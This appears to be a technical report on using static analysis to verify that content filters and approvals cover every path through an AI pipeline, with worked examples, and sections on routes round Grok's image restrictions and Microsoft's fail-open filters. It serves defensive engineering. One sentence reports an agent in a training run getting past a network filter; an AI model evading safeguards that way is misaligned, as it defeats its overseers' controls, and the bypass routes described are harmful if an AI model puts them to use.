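# Verifying that a safety property holds on every path through an AI system

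## The problem and the ideas the check relies on

An AI product usually combines a model with software that receives a request, screens it, looks up documents, builds a prompt, calls the model, screens the reply and sends it out. This chain of stages, from input to delivered output or action, is a *pipeline*, and one possible sequence of stages through it is a *path*. Most pipelines have many paths because engineers add retries, shortcuts and error handling to the main one. A safety property such as "every reply has passed a filter" can hold on the main path but fail on a shortcut that someone added later to save time.

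Verifying the property on every path means showing that it holds in every run the pipeline could produce, including runs nobody has seen yet. The check does this with *static analysis*, which derives facts about all runs of a program from its code, or from a graph of its stages, without running it. Compiler writers developed much of it in the 1970s to make programs faster, and aircraft makers now use it on flight software.

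### A help-desk assistant with seven stages

Take a company's help-desk assistant, built as follows:

1. receive the customer's message
2. input filter, which accepts or rejects the message
3. retrieve documents that bear on it
4. assemble the prompt
5. model
6. output filter, which accepts or rejects the reply
7. deliver the reply

The software can also take three side routes. If the input filter times out, the software jumps from stage 2 to stage 4 so that the customer does not have to wait. If the model's output is a request for another document, the software goes from stage 5 back to stage 3. In streaming mode, the customer sees the reply piece by piece as the model produces it, so the software goes straight from stage 5 to stage 7.

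That makes seven stages and nine arrows. If the model never requests another document, there are four possible paths, since the filter either finishes or times out and streaming is either on or off. Each extra document request the model can make adds four more, so the number of paths is unlimited if nothing in the code caps the requests.

### What testing leaves open

Testing the assistant cannot show that a claim holds for all runs, even if testers send it messages, force a timeout or two, switch streaming on, and look at the output. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic argument for this in *On the reliability of programs*, using the example of a single machine instruction, the multiplication of two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at 2¹⁴ per second his university's machine would have needed about 30,000 years to try each of them once.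 Any sample that testers had time to run would miss whole classes of critical cases.

Dijkstra argued that a multiplier must get every pair of numbers right, even though the machine will only ever multiply a tiny fraction of them, because programmers write with variables and not particular numbers. Similarly, whoever writes stage 7 of the help desk on the assumption that replies arrive filtered is relying on that for every message a customer might send. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to reveal bugs "but never to show their absence".

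Testing the stages one at a time also leaves room for small chances of error to add up. Dijkstra reasoned that if a program has *N* components, each correct with probability *p*, the chance that the whole program is correct is at most *p* to the power *N*. For seven stages at 99 per cent each, that is at most about 93 per cent. Separate tests also don't check how the stages are connected. Both filters could work perfectly, and a message could still bypass them through a timeout followed by streaming.

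Hillel Wayne points out an exception to Dijkstra's slogan in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has finitely many inputs, trying them all is a proof. This doesn't directly help with the assistant, because customers can type anything. But the assistant's graph is finite even though its runs are not, so a procedure that works on the graph can cover all of it. Dijkstra's remedy was similar. He wanted programmers to use a program's internal structure to argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too.

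Static analysis automates much of that reasoning. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024) explains that, with suitable approximations, static analysis can check all possible executions of a program and guarantee properties of them. The approximations can also cause *false alarms*, which are reported violations that no real run can produce.

### Facts, joins and transfer functions

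The analysis attaches a fact to each point in the pipeline. The simplest useful version uses two facts. *Checked* means that every path to the point has gone through a filter that ran to completion. *Possibly unchecked* means that the analysis cannot establish this, whether or not anything harmful has got through.

The analysis orders the facts with less reassuring ones higher, so checked ⊑ possibly unchecked. Where two paths meet, it needs a single fact that covers both, and it takes the lowest one that does. This is the *join*, written ⊔. Checked joined with checked is checked, and every other combination gives possibly unchecked. At stage 4, for instance, where the arrows from retrieval and the timeout meet, the result is possibly unchecked if either arrow carries that fact.

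A *lattice* is an ordered set of facts in which any two have a join and a greatest fact below both. A lattice can have just two facts, but larger ones can record more, such as how private a piece of data is.

A *transfer function* is the rule that gives the fact after a stage from the fact before it. On the two-point lattice only four rules are possible, so one can simply go through them:

- A filter that has finished gives checked, whatever came in.
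- Retrieval leaves the fact as it was, since the fact concerns the route that the request has taken and not the documents that join it on the way.
- Stage 1 gives possibly unchecked, because it lets in new material that no filter has seen.
- The remaining rule would swap the two facts, so that worse news going in gave better news coming out.

The theory excludes the swap by requiring transfer functions to be *monotone*, meaning a less reassuring fact going in never gives a more reassuring fact coming out. A stage with several exits can have a separate rule for each. The input filter gives "checked" on its normal exit, and on its timeout exit it passes on the fact it received.

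All of this fits in one equation per stage. Write *x*(*n*) for the fact before stage *n*, and *f*(*m*→*n*) for the transfer function of stage *m* on its exit towards *n*. Then

*x*(*n*) = ⊔ *f*(*m*→*n*)(*x*(*m*)), joined over all arrows *m* → *n*.

### Climbing to the least fixed point

The equations are circular because the fact before stage 3 depends on stage 5, which depends on stage 4, which depends on stage 3. To solve them, the analysis starts with the bottom fact everywhere and applies the rules repeatedly, raising facts only where the rules require it. When applying all the rules again changes nothing, the analysis has reached a *fixed point* and can stop.

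The analysis starts by marking every stage "checked" because it has not yet followed any path, and so has not found one that arrives unchecked. It must then run to completion. If it stops before an unchecked result from one arrow has been carried round the loop, some stages may still be wrongly marked "checked".

Equations like these can have several solutions, and the climb from the bottom finds the least fixed point, the solution that marks the fewest stages "possibly unchecked". Suppose the engineers removed the timeout route, so that only checked requests entered the loop of stages 3, 4 and 5. Marking all three stages "possibly unchecked" would still satisfy the equations, because each mark would follow from the one before it in the loop. The least fixed point leaves those marks out because nothing outside the loop supports them.

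The general procedure goes back to Gary Kildall's *A unified approach to global program optimization* (1973). Its first example is constant propagation, in which a compiler finds the variables that are certain to hold a known value at a given point, so that it can do the arithmetic in advance. The sample program sets *a* to 1 and *c* to 0, then repeats four steps in a loop: *b* := 2, *d* := *a* + *b*, *e* := *b* + *c*, *c* := 4.

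When the analysis first reaches the loop, the known constants are *a* = 1 and *c* = 0. One pass through the loop gives *b* = 2, *d* = 3, *e* = 2 and finally *c* = 4. At the top of the loop, the analysis combines these facts with the original ones. It keeps only *a* = 1, because *c* has a different value in each set and only one set has values for *b*, *d* and *e*. A second pass, starting from *a* = 1 alone, still gives *b* = 2 and *d* = 3, but *e* is no longer a constant. The result at the top of the loop is again *a* = 1, so the analysis ends. If it had stopped after the first pass, the compiler could have replaced *e* with 2 throughout, which is correct only in the loop's first iteration.

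Kildall saw that one could define the right answer by following each path separately and keeping only what holds on all of them. He also saw that this definition cannot serve as a procedure, because the number of paths may be unbounded. He proved that his algorithm halts and gives this same answer regardless of the order in which it visits the nodes. For a pipeline, the analyst therefore writes one rule per stage, and the algorithm handles the branching.

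The equality with the all-paths answer depends on each transfer function giving the same result whether it is applied after merging two facts or to each fact before merging. Every monotone rule on the two-point lattice satisfies this condition, so merging early loses nothing for the help-desk graph. On richer lattices, a monotone rule can fail it. For example, if *x* and *y* are 2 and 3 on one branch and 3 and 2 on the other, their sum is 5 either way, but an analysis that merges first loses both values and cannot determine the sum, so its answer is still safe but less informative.

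Kildall's paper orders facts the opposite way from this report. It merges them with a *meet*, the mirror image of the join, and the facts descend as the analysis proceeds. Textbooks often present "must" analyses, which determine what holds on every path, in the same way. The two conventions are equivalent because turning the diagram over changes meet to join and the greatest fixed point to the least. Whether "top" in a tool's output is good or bad news depends on which convention the tool follows.

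### Why the climb ends

In a lattice of finite height, a fact can rise only a limited number of times before it reaches the top. Kildall bounds the number of updates by the number of nodes times the length of the longest chain of facts. On the two-point lattice, each of the seven facts can rise only once, so the help-desk analysis makes at most seven updates, even though the graph has infinitely many paths.

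Some useful lattices have no such limit. Suppose the analyst wants to bound how many extra documents one request can pull in. The natural facts are intervals, which *Static Program Analysis Part 5*, by Møller and Schwartzbach, orders by inclusion and allows to have infinite end points. Before stage 3 the count starts at [0, 0]. The return arrow from stage 5 makes it [0, 1], then [0, 2], then [0, 3], and if the code has no cap, the interval keeps growing forever.

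Patrick and Radhia Cousot's *Abstract interpretation* (1977) showed that Kildall's algorithm and several others compute program properties as limits of finite sequences, which start with the bottom fact and apply the rules once more at each step. For sequences that do not end, the paper introduced methods that approximate the limit in finitely many steps. The best known is *widening*, which replaces a fact that keeps growing with a much larger one that covers everything the growth could reach. For example, if an upper bound has gone from 0 to 1 to 2, widening raises it to infinity, and applying the rules again leaves the range [0, ∞] unchanged.

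Widening can produce a bound that is too loose. If the code allows at most three extra documents, [0, ∞] is true but loses the cap. Applying the rules again, starting from the widened fact, can recover [0, 3] here, because the test for the cap limits the interval on the return arrow. This second phase is called *narrowing*, and it does not always recover what widening lost.

### Soundness, completeness and false alarms

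An analysis is *sound* if it never reports that a property holds when the property can fail. It is *complete* if it also proves the property whenever the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because an analyser that always returned "possibly unchecked" would be sound. It is harder to be sound and still prove something.

False alarms come from details the analysis leaves out. Suppose the help-desk software switches streaming off whenever the input filter has timed out. Every real reply then passes at least one filter. The graph still contains the route 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, because an arrow shows that the software can go from one stage to another but not under what conditions. The analysis therefore reports a violation that cannot happen. Recording at each point whether the input filter timed out would remove the false alarm, but it would require a larger lattice and more work.

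For arbitrary programs, refinement cannot remove all false alarms without giving up something else. This follows from Rice's theorem, which applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

No analyser can tell, for every program, whether an unchecked reply can reach a customer. If we add a line that delivers an unchecked reply to the end of any program that only calculates and sends nothing, the combined program delivers the reply exactly when the calculation finishes. A perfect analyser could therefore decide whether an arbitrary program halts, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of the theorem for both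 finding sound statements about a program and checking statements that someone has supplied.

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that a verification tool has to give up full automation, generality or completeness. A proof assistant gives up automation and needs a person to work patiently through the proof. Model checking, which explores every state of a finite model, is sound and complete for the model, but someone has to build the model and it may not match the system. Static analysis usually keeps automation and gives up completeness. Rice's theorem is not an obstacle for the help-desk graph as drawn, because the graph has only seven stages and two facts, so every question about it is decidable. The theorem becomes an obstacle when the question is which arrows the code behind the graph can actually take, and in what combinations.

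Urban and Miné also note that real tools may be sound only for part of a programming language, for arithmetic without rounding errors, or under assumptions that someone must check by other means. They insist that a tool make these limits explicit. For a pipeline, the most important assumption is that the graph is complete. If the assistant also has a cache that sends old replies straight to stage 7, and the graph omits that path, the analysis can be sound for the graph but still reach a wrong conclusion about the product.

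Astrée, an analyser for C code built on the Cousots' theory, checks aircraft software for errors such as overflows and invalid memory accesses. According to Urban and Miné, it handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms. It uses more than 40 kinds of lattice to do this, each suited to one aspect of the code. Specialists put a great deal of work into one class of programs to achieve that precision, and there is no reason to expect it from a general tool applied to a new pipeline.

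Machine learning had nothing comparable when Urban and Miné surveyed it in April 2021. Most of the methods they found dealt with trained neural networks, and the complete ones generally needed several hours for networks of hundreds or thousands of neurons. Few methods covered training or data preparation. They judged the field "still far away" from verifying the whole machine-learning pipeline, meaning the process from data collection through training to deployment, not the handling of a single request. The help-desk assistant is easier to analyse in one respect, because receiving, retrieving, assembling and delivering are ordinary code, and an analyst can derive their transfer functions from the source. Stage 5 and any filter built on a learned classifier get their behaviour from trained weights, so the analyst has to assume their transfer functions or justify them by other means.

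## Stating the property and listing the paths

A checkable claim specifies a point in the pipeline, a fact that must hold whenever a run reaches that point, and the data the fact concerns. For the help-desk assistant, one such claim is that when a reply reaches stage 7, the output filter has finished running on that reply and accepted it. The claim "the system is filtered" can't be checked because it doesn't specify which filter, which text or when.

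Which paths fail depends on which data the property names. The facts used so far, "checked" and "possibly unchecked", only record whether a request has gone through some filter. A streamed reply therefore counts as checked if the input filter finished, even though that filter examined the customer's message and no filter has examined the reply. A product manager could mean any of three things by "filtered", and each fails on a different number of the four paths without extra document requests. "Some filter finished" fails only on the path where a timeout is followed by streaming, "the output filter accepted this reply" fails on both streaming paths, and "both filters finished" fails on three paths.

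The point must also come late enough for the necessary information to exist. Suppose the company lets the assistant issue refunds and wants each refund to go to the customer who placed the order. The input filter can't check this, because at stage 2 the model has not yet chosen an order. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a general version of this argument against relying on a single guardrail. In the paper's example, a care robot plans to visit three rooms. The plan can satisfy every policy and still be wrong, because one room is closed for a clinical procedure, which the robot only learns from its surroundings.

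### Four kinds of property

*Coverage* means that a given stage has finished before the run reaches a given point. The claim about the output filter and stage 7 is a coverage claim. It concerns only the order of stages, so the analyst can use the graph to check it without knowing how accurate the filter is.

*Preservation* means that whenever the filter would accept a later stage's input, it would also accept that stage's output. Suppose stage 7 shortens replies to fit in a text message. The output filter accepts a reply that explains how to open a device and ends with a warning to unplug it first. If stage 7 cuts off the warning, the customer gets a text that the filter never checked and might have rejected. Coverage still holds because the filter ran on the full reply.

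An *input guarantee* limits the range, format or size of what a stage receives. For example, it might guarantee that the prompt entering stage 5 is never longer than the model can read, or that the order number in a refund request always has eight digits. Ordinary code can enforce such limits, and lattices of intervals or formats can track them from one stage to the next.

*Flow* properties require that a given source not affect a given action. For example, the company may want to be sure that text in a retrieved document cannot change the address the assistant sends a reply to. A single run cannot show this, because the property requires the address to be the same in two runs that differ only in the document.

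One business rule may need all four. If refunds above $50 require a manager's approval, the approval stage must run before the payment (coverage), and no later stage may change an approved 45 to 55 by converting the currency (preservation). The amount must be a positive number no larger than the order price (an input guarantee), and a sentence in a retrieved document must not determine who gets the money (flow).

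### Requirements that code can and cannot guarantee

"The answer is truthful" fits none of the four kinds. No stage compares the reply with the world, so an analyst has no rule from which to derive that the reply is true. The company could add a second model that judges whether the retrieved documents support the reply. The analyst could then prove coverage, meaning that every reply goes through the judge, but whether a reply is true would still depend on the judge's accuracy and on the documents.

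In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) measured how many requirements for AI agents ordinary code can enforce. They call such code a *symbolic guardrail*, as opposed to a neural guardrail, which relies on a model's judgement. They started by searching for benchmarks, the sets of test tasks researchers use to compare agents. The search returned 553 papers. After narrowing the search and screening the results, they had 80 benchmarks for agent safety or security.

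Of the 80 benchmarks, 49 stated no safety or security requirement, and another 19 gave only goals too vague to verify, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", with "unsafe" left undefined. Only seven stated verifiable requirements, and two of those applied them only to single tasks. The other five had rules for the whole agent, and all five concerned agents with a narrow job. That makes sense, because an airline agent with a dozen tools has few enough ways to go wrong that someone can write them down.

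The researchers then classified the requirements in three benchmarks by hand. Their headline figure of 74 per cent comes from these three, not from the 80.

| Benchmark | Agent's job | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | in-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
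| Total | | 126 | 93 (74%) |

The researchers added MedAgentBench to cover another high-stakes field and had language models write a policy for it. It was not among the 80 because it was not originally a test of safety or security. Without it, the share is 59 of 69, or 86 per cent. Both figures describe benchmark policies for narrow agents, and the share could be quite different for a company's own policy.

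Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that the person cancelling a ticket owns it. The other five needed either rules about the order of actions or tracking of where information goes. The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, following a set procedure, and common-sense judgements. Some of these become enforceable if the company accepts a different rule. For example, the rule "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it" leaves the model to decide what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's message is exactly the word "compensation". Code can guarantee that rule, but it would turn away many customers who asked in other words.

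In the last part of the study, agents worked through the benchmark tasks with the policy in their prompt. Without guardrails, between 20 and 78 per cent of runs broke a requirement that code could have enforced, depending on the model, the tools and whether the simulated user was trying to cause a violation. With guardrails, no runs did, but this follows from the design, because the guardrails reject every call that they would count as a violation. Agents with guardrails also did not complete fewer tasks, which is more informative. On CAR-bench, their success rate rose from 59 to 72 per cent.

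The zero also depends on coverage. The agents could reach the tools only through versions that the researchers had wrapped in checks. If a company wrapped its refund tool the same way but left an older, unwrapped copy running for its mobile app, the guarantee would not cover the app.

### A procedure for listing the paths

Listing arrows is easier than listing whole paths. Ten independent on-off conditions, such as streaming or a timeout, can produce 1,024 combinations but may add only about ten arrows to the graph, and the analysis covers the combinations.

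A good place to start is the point named in the property, working backwards. For stage 7 of the help desk, the analyst asks which code can send text to a customer, then what can call that code, and so on back to an entry point. This turns up routes that nobody thinks of as part of the assistant, such as a nightly job that emails unanswered questions together with a draft reply. The analyst then goes through the usual sources of extra arrows:

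1. Products and endpoints. List every way in, including the web chat, the mobile app, the API and any partner's site that embeds the assistant. If two of them run different code, they need separate graphs. A compressed copy of the model also gets its own entry, because its replies can differ.
2. Streaming. Find out whether the filter reads each piece of the reply before the customer does, or afterwards.
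3. Timeouts and errors. For every stage, ask what runs next if it is late, crashes or returns something unreadable. Error messages are outputs too, and some of them quote the text that caused the error.
4. Retries. When the output filter rejects a reply and the software asks the model for another, the second reply should go through the filter as well. Check what the customer gets after the last retry fails.
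5. Caches. A stored reply passed whichever filter was running when the software stored it, which may have been a weaker one. If the cache ignores who is asking, it can also give one customer another's answer.
6. Backup models. When the main provider is down, the software may switch to a model with different built-in filters, or none.
7. Tool results. Documents and search results usually enter after the input filter. In the help desk, everything that stage 3 retrieves does.
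8. Administrator and test modes. Look for debug switches, staff accounts and settings that a caller can change for a single request. Training systems need the same treatment: OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter, a case of an uncovered route.

For each arrow in the graph, the analyst records what triggers it, which stage comes next, and the line of code or the setting that proves the arrow exists. Tools can extract part of the graph from source code automatically, but they miss arrows that depend on a setting in a cloud provider's control panel.

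### Grok in January 2026

The image tools of Grok, xAI's chatbot, show what happens when a restriction applies to only one route. People could reach these tools by replying to the Grok account on the social network X, using an edit function on images in X, or using a separate app and website. In late December 2025, users began asking the Grok account to undress people in real photos. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

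On Friday 9 January 2026, free users who asked the Grok account for an image began to get a message that they needed a paid subscription. The standalone app still made images without one, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). In an article reposted on SoylentNews, WIRED's journalists described testing free accounts, which could not make images on X but could on Grok's app and website. On X, the limit stopped only free users' public replies to Grok. TechSpot (2026) reported that users could still edit images on the desktop site, or by long-pressing an image in the X app.

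On Wednesday 14 January, X announced that it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users. Matthews (2026) wrote in the Washington Times the next day that free users could still alter images through the edit button on X, and that X's statement did not mention the standalone site. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, could still upload a photo to the standalone tool and use it to put the person in a bikini. Guardian reporters used the standalone app to turn photos of clothed women into clips of them undressing. Diciu reports in *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images* that they could then share the clips on X with no sign of moderation.

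The limit of 9 January checked whether the user had paid, not what the image showed, so even applying it on every route would not have established anything about the content. The measure of 14 January did concern the content, but X described it as applying to the Grok account, which was only one of the routes. A claim about the whole system would have been that no Grok product returns an edited photo of a real person until a check for sexualised content has accepted the result. To test that claim, an analyst would have had to list the edit button, the app and the website.

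Some of the failures had another cause. TechSpot also relayed tests by The Verge in which people in the UK got past the restriction on X, often by rephrasing the request. This suggests that a check ran but failed to block the requests, which a complete list of routes would not have fixed. Bouchaud's result points more clearly to a missing or weaker check on one route, because he could produce nudity on Grok.com that he could not get from Grok on X. The testers could see only the outputs, so neither test shows which checks the standalone tools ran.

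The choice of test data also matters. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a reporter who uploaded photos of himself and got sexualised images from the Grok app, from Grok on X and from the website, where he did not need an account. X's statement had referred to "real people", which includes men, so a test that used only photos of women would have missed these failures.

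The list needs a separate entry for images that people have already made. In June 2026, Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). A filter on new requests doesn't affect stored images unless someone also runs it on them.

### Microsoft's filters when they are late or unavailable

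Outsiders could only probe Grok, but Microsoft documents many of the routes through its filters. Its cloud service offers models from OpenAI and others with content filters, which are classifiers that look for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. A company could use these filters as stages 2 and 6 of the help desk.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two streaming modes. In the default mode, the service holds back each chunk of the reply, runs the filter on it, and releases it only if it passes. The customer sees the reply in bursts, but the filter has checked each one first, so coverage holds. In Asynchronous Filter mode, the service sends each piece of text immediately and runs the filter alongside. If the filter finds a violation, the stream stops, and Microsoft guarantees the signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That can be 150 words or more that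 the customer has already read. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the block covers characters 65 to 1,056, all of which the service had already sent.

The asynchronous mode therefore supports only a weaker claim, that the service flags a detected violation within a bounded distance. The service reports how far the filter has read, so an application can recover the stronger claim by holding back everything beyond that position, but it then loses the speed the mode was chosen for.

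When the mode was new, Microsoft (2023) restricted it to approved customers because harmful text could appear before the signal. Microsoft now lists it as open to all customers, and anyone with permission to change the filter settings can switch it on in the control panel. They may do so without thinking about safety. AI SDK's developer help page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* passes on users' advice to fix slow, chunky streaming by changing the filter from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter". The application's code stays the same, so a reviewer who reads only the code would not notice that the coverage claim was no longer true.

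A late or broken filter creates a more serious gap. Microsoft stated in its documentation as of November 2025 that if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, "your request will still complete without content filtering". The response carries HTTP status 200, the normal success code, and the usual marker that the model has finished its reply. The only sign that filtering did not happen is an error object inside the response with the message "The contents are not filtered". Engineers call this *failing open*. The help desk's timeout route also fails open, but the company's own engineers chose that behavior.

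The filter has two exits, and both return status 200. If the application looks only at the status, it cannot tell them apart, and any reply that reaches stage 7 may be unchecked. If the application looks for the error and withholds the reply when it finds one, only checked replies continue. It is safer still to turn on annotations, which list the filter's verdict for each category, and to deliver a reply only when the verdicts are present. This also catches a response that contains neither a verdict nor an error. The field names need care because Microsoft's example of the error uses `content_filter_result`, while its examples of verdicts use `content_filter_results`. The error may not be rare, since one user on Microsoft's community forum reported getting it every time.

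The settings add more arrows. A caller can name a different guardrail (Microsoft's term for a set of filter controls) in a request's header, and Microsoft confirms that this overrides the deployment's guardrail. Requests with images cannot use this option and get the default guardrail. In a chat, the service checks the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so those checks do not cover retrieved documents if stage 4 of the help desk puts them into the system message. The filters do not apply to audio models such as Whisper, and approved customers can turn them off.

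An agent's guardrail replaces that of the model underneath it, so strict settings on the model do not help if the agent's are loose. In Microsoft's example, an agent has violence checks only on the user's input and the final output, so nothing scans for violence in what the agent sends to its tools or gets back from them. Adding checks at those points may not be enough, because Microsoft lists only eight tools that support them. For any other tool, the checks have no effect even when configured. If the help desk's stage 3 were a tool outside that list, the control panel would show a check on retrieved documents, but the check would never run.

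Microsoft explains that administrators can require minimum controls on every model deployment in a subscription. This closes some paths at once. But an agent's guardrail overrides its model's, so the analyst still has to examine each agent separately.

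## Checking that a filter or approval lies on every path

Once an analyst has a precise claim and a list of arrows, they can check coverage by hand in a few minutes for a graph as small as the help desk's. One such claim is that the input filter has finished running on a request by the time the request reaches the model at stage 5.

### The help desk by hand

Besides the main route from stage 1 to stage 7, the graph has the arrows 2→4 (timeout), 5→3 (another document) and 5→7 (streaming). Putting each stage's rule into the general equation gives one line per stage:

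- *x*(2) = possibly unchecked
- *x*(3) = checked ⊔ *x*(5)
- *x*(4) = *x*(3) ⊔ *x*(2)
- *x*(5) = *x*(4)
- *x*(6) = *x*(5)
- *x*(7) = checked ⊔ *x*(5)

Stage 1 needs no line because no arrow leads into it. In the line for stage 3, "checked" comes from the filter's normal exit and *x*(5) comes from the return arrow. In the line for stage 4, the timeout exit passes on the fact *x*(2) unchanged.

The analyst marks every stage "checked" and then works down the list, always using the newest facts.

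| Before stage | Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | checked | possibly unchecked | possibly unchecked | possibly unchecked |
| 3 | checked | checked | possibly unchecked | possibly unchecked |
| 4 | checked | possibly unchecked | possibly unchecked | possibly unchecked |
| 5 | checked | possibly unchecked | possibly unchecked | possibly unchecked |
| 6 | checked | possibly unchecked | possibly unchecked | possibly unchecked |
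| 7 | checked | possibly unchecked | possibly unchecked | possibly unchecked |

In the first pass, stage 2 becomes possibly unchecked because the message has only just arrived. Stage 3 stays checked for now because stage 5 still has its starting mark. Stage 4 becomes possibly unchecked because an unchecked request can reach it along the timeout arrow, and stages 5, 6 and 7 then become possibly unchecked too. In the second pass, stage 3 becomes possibly unchecked because the return arrow leads to it from stage 5. The third pass changes nothing, so the second had reached the fixed point.

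So the claim fails at stage 5. It also fails at stage 3, though less obviously. An unchecked message can skip retrieval the first time and still trigger a document search later, when the model asks for another document. A reviewer who looked only at the arrow from the filter to retrieval would miss this, because the filter sends a request along that arrow only after it has finished.

To find a witness path, the analyst notes beside each change which arrow caused it. Stage 5 changed because of the arrow from stage 4, stage 4 because of the arrow from stage 2, and stage 2 because of the arrow from stage 1. Reading these notes in reverse order gives the path 1-2-4-5. An engineer can reproduce the failure by slowing the filter until it times out and then sending a message.

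Now suppose the engineers send timeouts to a new stage 8, which tells the customer to try again later. The arrow 2→4 disappears, so the line for stage 4 becomes *x*(4) = *x*(3). In the first pass only stages 2 and 8 become possibly unchecked, and the second pass changes nothing. The claim now holds at stage 5. The refusal has its own stage because it is a fixed sentence that needs no filter. Sending it through stage 7 would needlessly mark that stage possibly unchecked.

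Stage 7 is also marked "checked" after this repair, but that only means some filter finished running on the request. The analyst has to rerun the analysis with different rules to find out whether the output filter has accepted the reply. Stage 5 now gives "possibly unchecked", because the model has produced new text, and only an acceptance at stage 6 gives "checked". The streaming arrow then makes stage 7 possibly unchecked, with the witness path 1-2-3-4-5-7. Refusing requests after a timeout does not block this path. The software would have to hold back each piece of the reply until stage 6 has accepted it, as Microsoft's default streaming mode does.

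### Deleting the filter from the graph

A quicker way to test whether a stage lies on every path is to delete it from the graph and see whether the protected stage is still reachable from the start. If it isn't, every path to the protected stage went through the deleted one, and compiler writers say that the deleted stage *dominates* the protected stage. If it is still reachable, any remaining route is a witness path that bypasses the deleted stage.

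The test catches the streaming route. With stage 6 deleted, the path 1-2-3-4-5-7 still leads to the customer.

The test misses the timeout, however. In the original design, the only arrow from stage 1 leads to stage 2. Deleting stage 2 therefore makes every later stage unreachable, and the test reports that every request passes the input filter. But a request that follows the path 1-2-4-5 enters the filter and leaves without a verdict.

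Giving each outcome its own node fixes this. Stage 2 now only starts the filter. One arrow leads from it to node 2a, "finished", and then to stage 3. Another leads to node 2b, "timed out", and then to stage 4. Deleting 2a leaves the path 1-2-2b-4-5, so the test detects the same failure as the fixed-point analysis.

Deleting the "finished" node may still be too weak a test, because a filter also finishes when it rejects something. Teams sometimes run a new filter in a log-only mode, which records rejections but lets every message through. In that case, the test should delete the "accepted" node instead. Approvals need the same treatment, since a request still goes through the approval stage when a manager clicks "decline". For Microsoft's filters, outcomes have to be separated by whether the response contains a verdict, not by its status code.

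The test can also pass because the graph is incomplete. If someone left out the arrow that leads to the refund stage, that stage is unreachable whatever the analyst deletes. The analyst can catch this by first checking that the protected stage is reachable in the full graph.

Repeated actions are harder to check. Suppose a manager approves a refund, and the software lets the refund stage repeat for the customer's other orders. Deleting the approval stage makes refunds unreachable, so the test passes, even though one approval can lead to any number of refunds. The fixed-point analysis can catch this with a rule that the refund stage uses up the approval. The fact after a refund is then "not approved", and the repeat arrow carries it back to the start of the stage, where the analysis reports a violation.

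### Rules about order

Some rules require a stage only after certain other stages. For example, the company may want a person's approval between reading a customer's record and sending an email outside the company. Deleting the approval stage is too strict a test here, because it also flags emails the assistant sends without having read any record.

An analyst can write such a rule as a *finite automaton*, a small machine with a few states and a table that gives the next state after each event. This one starts in the state "clear":

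| State | After reading a record | After an approval | After sending an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | pending | clear | clear |
| pending | pending | clear | violation |

The analyst then searches the graph and the automaton together. Each item in the search pairs a stage of the graph with a state of the automaton. Suppose the model can read, ask for approval or send, and control returns to it after each action. The search starts at (model, clear). Reading a record leads to (model, pending), and sending an email from there leads to a violation. The witness path is model, read, model, send. Sending from (model, clear) is allowed, so the search does not flag emails that involve no record.

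The search can handle loops because it needs to visit each pair of stage and rule state at most once. A graph with 100 stages and a rule with three states have at most 300 pairs. This is again a fixed-point analysis, where the fact at each stage is the set of possible states and the join of two sets is their union.

The engineers could fix the violation by routing every email through approval. If that is too slow, they could make two copies of the model stage, one used before any record comes in and one used afterwards, and allow only the first to send emails directly.

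### What Agentproof found

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs checks like these on agents before deployment. It extracts the graph from software built with LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google ADK, which are libraries for connecting model calls and tools into a workflow. This saves people from describing the workflow by hand, which would have taken about 60 lines in a general-purpose model checker for one email workflow with eight nodes.

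Four of the tool's six structural checks look for faults in how the graph is connected: exits that no path reaches, loops that no path leaves, nodes with no way onward, and routing nodes with unconditional arrows. The fifth finds tool nodes that declare no tool, and the sixth checks whether the graph contains a human approval step. The tool also searches the graph together with automata that encode rules about order, and it prints a witness path when a check fails. In one workflow, the graph search found a path on which a drafted email got no human review, though none of ten random runs took that path.

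Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes each and ran the tool on them. Five (27 per cent) had structural defects, and ten (55 per cent) failed a policy that required human approval. The researchers note that these percentages are not base rates for real products, because they deliberately put typical defects into the workflows. On artificial graphs of 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about a tenth of a second.

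The 55 per cent figure also measures something weaker than coverage, because the check passes if there is a human step anywhere in the graph, even on a branch that no refund or email ever takes. The tool offers the node-removal test as an option, but this figure doesn't come from it. The paper reports a precision of 0.75 with one false alarm, which implies that the ten failures also included three definite violations and six that the researchers considered arguable.

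In LangGraph workflows, the tool recognises human steps by looking for "human" in the node's name, so its check can pass when an approval is missing. For example, it would count a node called "humanize_reply" that only makes the text sound friendlier. It would also raise a false alarm if an approval step were called "manager_review", because that name doesn't contain "human".

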